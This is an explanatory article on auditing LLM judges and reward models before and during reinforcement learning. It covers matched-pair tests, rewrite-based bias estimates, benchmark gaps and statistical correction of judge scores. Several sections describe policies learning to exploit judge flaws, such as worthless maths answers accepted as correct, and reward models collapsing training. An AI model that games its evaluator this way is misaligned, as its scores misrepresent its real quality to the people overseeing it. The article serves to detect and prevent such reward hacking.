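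The increase in length can be measured without a judge. So can accuracy on tests with fixed answers, which changed much less. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 62.6% and left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged. Both models improved on difficult science questions. Rubric training therefore removed little of the models' knowledge.

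However, exam questions can't show whether a model buries urgent advice in a long reply. The criteria that physicians wrote do cover this, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided whether each response met them. On responses that physicians had also labelled, DeepSeek's agreement with them had an F1 score of 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. It came closest to the physicians on emergency referrals, where both scored 0.65, and fell furthest behind on how complex a response should be, where it scored 0.45 against their 0.57.

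## How can an evaluator be audited for what it underweights?

A developer who waits for the trained policy to get worse finds out about a blind spot late. It is cheaper to audit the evaluator first, by giving it responses with known differences and checking whether its verdicts change as they should. An audit has seven steps:

1. List the properties that matter for the task and choose a reference standard for each.
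2. Build matched pairs that each change one property.
3. Have people check that every edit did what it was meant to do.
4. Measure how often the evaluator scores the better response in a pair higher, and how often it flags good and bad responses when it sees them alone.
5. Where it gets a pair wrong, ask it about the property directly.
6. Add up how much of the rubric's weight each property has.
7. Repeat the tests on the policy's own responses during training.

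### Deciding what should change the verdict

Editing a response can reveal a fault in an evaluator only if the developer knows how the edit should affect the verdict. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) describes an auditing tool that predicts, for every edit, whether the verdict should stay the same or get worse. In one audit, the tool's planning model excluded changes in length from the edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. The judge's rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might have deserved a higher score.

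The standard should also specify how serious each fault is, because models' ratings of seriousness don't agree without guidance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details, Cohen's kappa was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one, although the models and details also differed between the two tests. A clinician outside the study then applied the rubric to 12 findings and gave the same grade for nine of them and a grade one step away for the other three.

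### Building and checking the pairs

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early audit of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 requests and then damaged its answers in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, negating a fact, removing an essential fact or using the wrong units. Students compared the damaged answers with the originals and kept those that deserved a lower score. The final set had 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases.

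The evaluators missed more than half of the damage on average. These are GPT-4 Turbo's results when it scored one answer at a time:

| Prompt | Factual errors that left the score unchanged | Harmless edits that left the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Score and explanation | 54% | 71% |
| With a rubric | 73% | 96% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler prompts worked better for scoring single answers. But with the simpler prompt, the score also changed after 29% of the harmless edits, versus 4% with the rubric. The score changed more often after factual errors than after harmless edits, by 17 percentage points with the simple prompt and 23 with the rubric, so the rubric may have helped. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits covered all kinds of request and the rubric had only a three-point scale.

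An audit needs harmless edits as well as errors, because a judge can seem good at catching errors when it marks down most answers. Given a reference answer, Llama-3-70B gave a perfect score to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless paraphrases. The model is obsolete, but any audit that counts only caught errors would still favour a judge like this.

Later tools automate more of the work. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses fixed rules to make five kinds of edit, such as altering numbers, deleting names and repeating sentences, so the same code works in many languages. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates edits that should reverse a verdict and others that should not, such as changes in layout. MAWILE uses a second model to reject faulty edits and also runs the judge several times on each unedited item. Without repeat runs, a developer could mistake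 random variation for bias. In one test, reordering the rubric changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by more than a point in 15.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when nothing was changed.

The result also depends on which model writes the edits. On school mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna graded about 96% of the original answers correctly, but it detected only 41% of the damage when Qwen3.8-Max wrote the edits and 55% when Kimi K3 did. Two judges can therefore be compared only on the same edits. Averages over different kinds of damage can also hide a kind that a judge misses entirely. In the test with the reordered rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected many unmet requirements but none of the format violations.

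People should check the edits even when a model has already checked them. Deletions are especially easy to get wrong because the deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the text, as it often did in Fox and colleagues' medical notes. The test would then count a miss when a judge correctly passes the text.

### Catching an error for the right reason

A judge can catch a planted error without checking the property that the error tests. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a wrong answer that cites the old standard, and they matched it with three correct answers:

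- One cites the new standard.
- One cites the old standard, but for a date before the replacement existed.
- One cites a different old standard, which a newer document has updated but not replaced.

A judge that flags anything old would catch every wrong answer, but it would also flag the second and third correct ones. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. An audit of cake recipes would need a similar control, such as 220°C in a recipe whose original says 425°F. That temperature is correct, so a judge that flags it is objecting to high temperatures without checking them against the original.

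Shah and colleagues also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. They then gave the judges a list of replacements with half the entries missing, because real lists often have gaps. The next table covers the 24 errors that were not on the list.

| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone | Errors caught with the incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
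| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

With a correct list, all four judges caught nearly everything, as would a simple lookup without a language model. A developer who audited them only with a correct list would have missed the problem. Warning the judges that the list was incomplete let all but Gemma recover most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms. An audit should give the judge the same kind of material it will have in use, with the same gaps.

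### When a rewrite changes more than one property

Changing a single figure by hand is easy, but broad properties such as tone or helpfulness affect the whole response, so researchers usually have a model rewrite it. The rewrite then tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews and a property that should not matter, which was whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change its opening and corrected the typos without being asked. A reward model scored the versions of one review as follows:

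| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of 0, because the typos were removed from both.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) applies this comparison to a whole dataset. For a response that has the property, y′ is a rewrite without it, and y″ is a rewrite of y′ that restores it. The estimated effect of the property on the reward R is:

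δ = R(y″) − R(y′)

For a response that lacks the property, y′ adds it and y″ removes it again, so the sign reverses:

δ = R(y′) − R(y″)

The average δ estimates how much the property itself changes the reward. As the proportion of typos grew, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues also compared RATE with the simplest method, which subtracts the average reward of short responses from that of long ones. For several leading reward models of the time, RATE gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length. Much of the apparent length bias may therefore have come from other differences between long and short responses.

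RATE assumes that the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the property. If the rewriting model lengthened responses when making them more cautious and shortened them when making them less cautious, rewriting twice would not remove the effect of length, and the estimated effect of caution would include the effect of length. RATE is also awkward for factual errors, because the rewriting model has to know the correct fact to restore it. A small edit checked by a person is more reliable for these errors.

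### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose a developer wants to use a judge that scores responses from 1 to 10. The developer plants a factual error in a good response for 200 requests, and removes the headings and tables from a good response for another 200 without changing its content. People confirm every edit. The developer decides in advance to reject the judge unless the errors lower its scores more consistently than the loss of formatting does.

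| Result | Factual error | Plain layout |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores higher | 90 | 150 |
| Tie | 80 | 30 |
| Edited version scores higher | 30 | 20 |
| Paired discrimination | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| Edited versions flagged (score below 7) | 30% | 40% |
| Originals flagged | 20% | 20% |

Paired discrimination counts a tie as half, so for the errors it is (90 + 40)/200 = 0.65. To get the interval, the developer gives each pair a value of 1, 0.5 or 0 and calculates the standard deviation of the 200 values, which is 0.357. The margin of error is then:

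1.96 × 0.357 / √200 = 0.05

The two results differ by 0.175, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.24. The judge fails the test because plain layout lowers its scores more consistently than factual errors do. A correct response in plain text is also more likely to be flagged than a formatted one with an error.

Halving the margin of error would take four times as many pairs. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Fox and colleagues built several pairs from each medical consultation, so they calculated their intervals using the consultation as the unit.

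The difference between the scores depends on the size of the edits as well as how heavily the judge weights each quality. Subtler errors would lower the first score, and a milder change of layout would lower the second. The developer should therefore use errors and layouts from the policy's own responses. The developer can then usefully pair a correct plain-text response with a formatted one that contains an error, since the judge will have to compare such responses in training.

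### Finding the cause

The judge failed to score the original higher in 110 of the error pairs. The developer can show it both responses from each of those pairs and ask which is more accurate. If the judge is right in 58 of the 110 (53%), it is probably choosing at random. It is failing to detect the errors, and the developer can fix this by providing a source document or reference answer, or by using a better judge. If the judge is right in 100 (91%), it can usually detect the error but gives accuracy too little weight, so the developer should change how the score combines the properties.

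Most real results will fall in between. If the judge is right in 80 of the 110 pairs (73%), it probably recognised the error in about 45% of them and guessed in the rest, because 0.45 + 0.55/2 is about 0.73. The developer then has to fix both failures.

Reading the judge's explanations takes less work but is less informative. Doddapaneni and colleagues had another model search the explanations for errors that had not affected the score. It found some, which suggests that the judge detected those errors but underweighted them, but the explanations did not mention most of the missed errors either.

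A judge's explanation can also reveal that it reached a correct verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies.

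If the evaluator uses a rubric, the developer should also add up the weight given to each property, which requires no test responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, the criteria for avoiding errors had 3.6% of the weight. This total can't reveal a property missing from the developer's list, but comparing responses without the rubric sometimes will.

### What the benchmarks leave out

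Many developers choose an evaluator by its score on a public benchmark instead of auditing it themselves. Such a benchmark is like an audit with fixed questions. *FastGuide* (2026) describes two of them. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and presents every response in three styles to test whether polish hides errors. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Neither has a category for omissions or for honest statements of uncertainty, so a reward model could score well on both benchmarks and still penalise every hedge. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that fill other gaps. One varies the position of an error in a long response, and another tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's criteria.

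Scores on the older tests no longer separate evaluators well. Most of the evaluators that Lai and colleagues tested scored around 90% on RewardBench 2. They used two with nearly equal scores, Qwen3-14B (87.9%) and RRM-32B (88.5%), to train separate copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

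The two evaluators did differ in their reasons. When RRM-32B chose correctly on RewardBench 2, its explanation did not match the reference explanation 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. This may explain the collapse, though two evaluators are too few to prove it. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them, so its mismatch rate of 1.7% means little.

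*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always train a better policy, and that the model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. One reason, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that ordinary accuracy penalizes every wrong ranking equally, although some hardly affect training and a few even help. Versions of the score that account for this usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but sometimes still predicted it poorly.

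### Which flaws will a policy exploit?

An audit may uncover many flaws, and the developer has to decide which to fix first. The obvious choice is the one that the judge accepts most often, but a policy can't learn to exploit a flaw that it never produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine the two rates in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

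Suppose each training step has 256 responses. One flaw appears in 4% of them, and the judge accepts it half the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 5.1 rewarded responses per step. A second flaw appears in only 0.3% of responses, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second flaw as more dangerous, even though the first is rewarded about seven times as often.

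Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges wrongly accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. They recorded each flaw's exposure before training, then trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO against seven judges in 36 main runs. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. In these runs, the policy never learned to exploit a flaw with an exposure below 1.92.

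The policy would not have started producing the flaws on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of them, so the researchers first added them to about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples. In each of six further runs, they added only two flaws, which together appeared in 3–3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which the measures gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in all six runs. Acceptance alone was wrong in four of them, and frequency alone was wrong in the other two.

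The policy exploited the judge's flaws only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepted was often the only one in its GRPO group to get a reward, so it influenced the policy about 2.6 times as much as it would have on an easy problem. Developers should test the judge on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, as Zhou's results on self-judging also suggest.

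Fixing the flaw with the highest exposure may delay exploitation only briefly. When the researchers blocked the flaw that the policy had ended up exploiting in two of the runs, it exploited a different one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In several other runs, a second flaw with a higher acceptance rate eventually replaced the first. Exposure measured before training can't predict this, because the frequencies change as the policy learns.

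A developer could use the same product to rank subtler faults, such as invented citations or missing warnings. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because it covered only one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and flaws that software could recognise.

### Repeating the audit during training

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that do well on one model's responses can do much worse on another's. Training gradually turns the policy into a different model, so Lyu and colleagues checked theirs every ten steps. At each check, the policy answered 100 problems twice, and a rule-based program that didn't affect the reward compared the answers with the known solutions. They recorded an exploit when the share of wrong answers that showed a particular flaw and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a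 row.

Open-ended tasks have no such program, so people must label a sample of the policy's latest responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) proposes a minimum report for safety judges that would suit these checks. It includes the share of unsafe responses caught, the share of safe responses wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct, and a breakdown by category. The breakdown is essential because, in Yue and Vance's experiment, the overall refusal rate hid the loss of the former capitals.

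### Estimating true quality from an imperfect judge

A small set of human labels can also correct the average that a judge reports. Suppose the judge flags 30% of 10,000 responses as bad. People label another 200 at random and find 33 bad ones. The judge flagged 27 of those 33, so its detection rate, d, is 81.8%. It also flagged 33 of the 167 good ones, which makes its false-alarm rate, f, 19.8%. If the true share of bad responses is θ, the judge should flag this share of all responses:

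f + (d − f) × θ

Setting this equal to 30% and solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.30 − 0.198) / (0.818 − 0.198) = 16.5%

The judge's own figure was nearly twice as high. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 24%, the corrected figure would be 10.4%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work out how precise such estimates can be. With n human labels and nothing else, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. Adding N responses that only the judge has labelled multiplies it by:

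- 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N), if the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from the same n labels
- 1/(1 + ρ² × N/n), if the developer already knows the error rates exactly

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's, and ρ² is about 0.25 in the example. The formulas are approximations for large samples, and they give these results:

| Information used | Margin of error (95%) | Human labels needed for the same precision |
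|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels | ±5.1 points | 200 |
| The same, plus 10,000 judge labels | ±4.5 points | 266 |
| The same, with the judge's error rates known exactly | ±1.4 points | about 2,730 |

In the second row, 10,000 labels from the judge help only as much as 66 more labels from people. More judge labels would hardly help, because uncertainty about the judge's error rates limits the estimate. The third row isn't achievable in practice, but it shows how much a developer could gain by learning more about those rates.

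Shen and colleagues try to get part of that gain by restricting each error rate to a range that the human labels support. In the example, the ranges would be roughly 72–88% for detection and 17–24% for false alarms. Their method then finds the values within those ranges that best fit all the labels. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the responses by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. If the ranges are wrong, though, the estimate will be biased, and collecting more judge labels won't fix it. When bad responses are rare, mistakes about the false-alarm rate distort the estimate most.

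A few hundred labels can also improve the judge's individual verdicts. When Cao and colleagues refitted their attribute weights to match a dataset's labels, the first 128 to 256 labels produced most of the improvement on the three datasets they tested.

All these corrections require labelled answers from the current policy. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before the policy was trained and 91% afterwards, and the experiment's figures imply that it accepted nearly all the right ones. After training, it accepted 94% of all answers. A developer who corrected that 94% using the old error rate of 65% would estimate the policy's accuracy at (0.94 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 83%, when it was about 20%.
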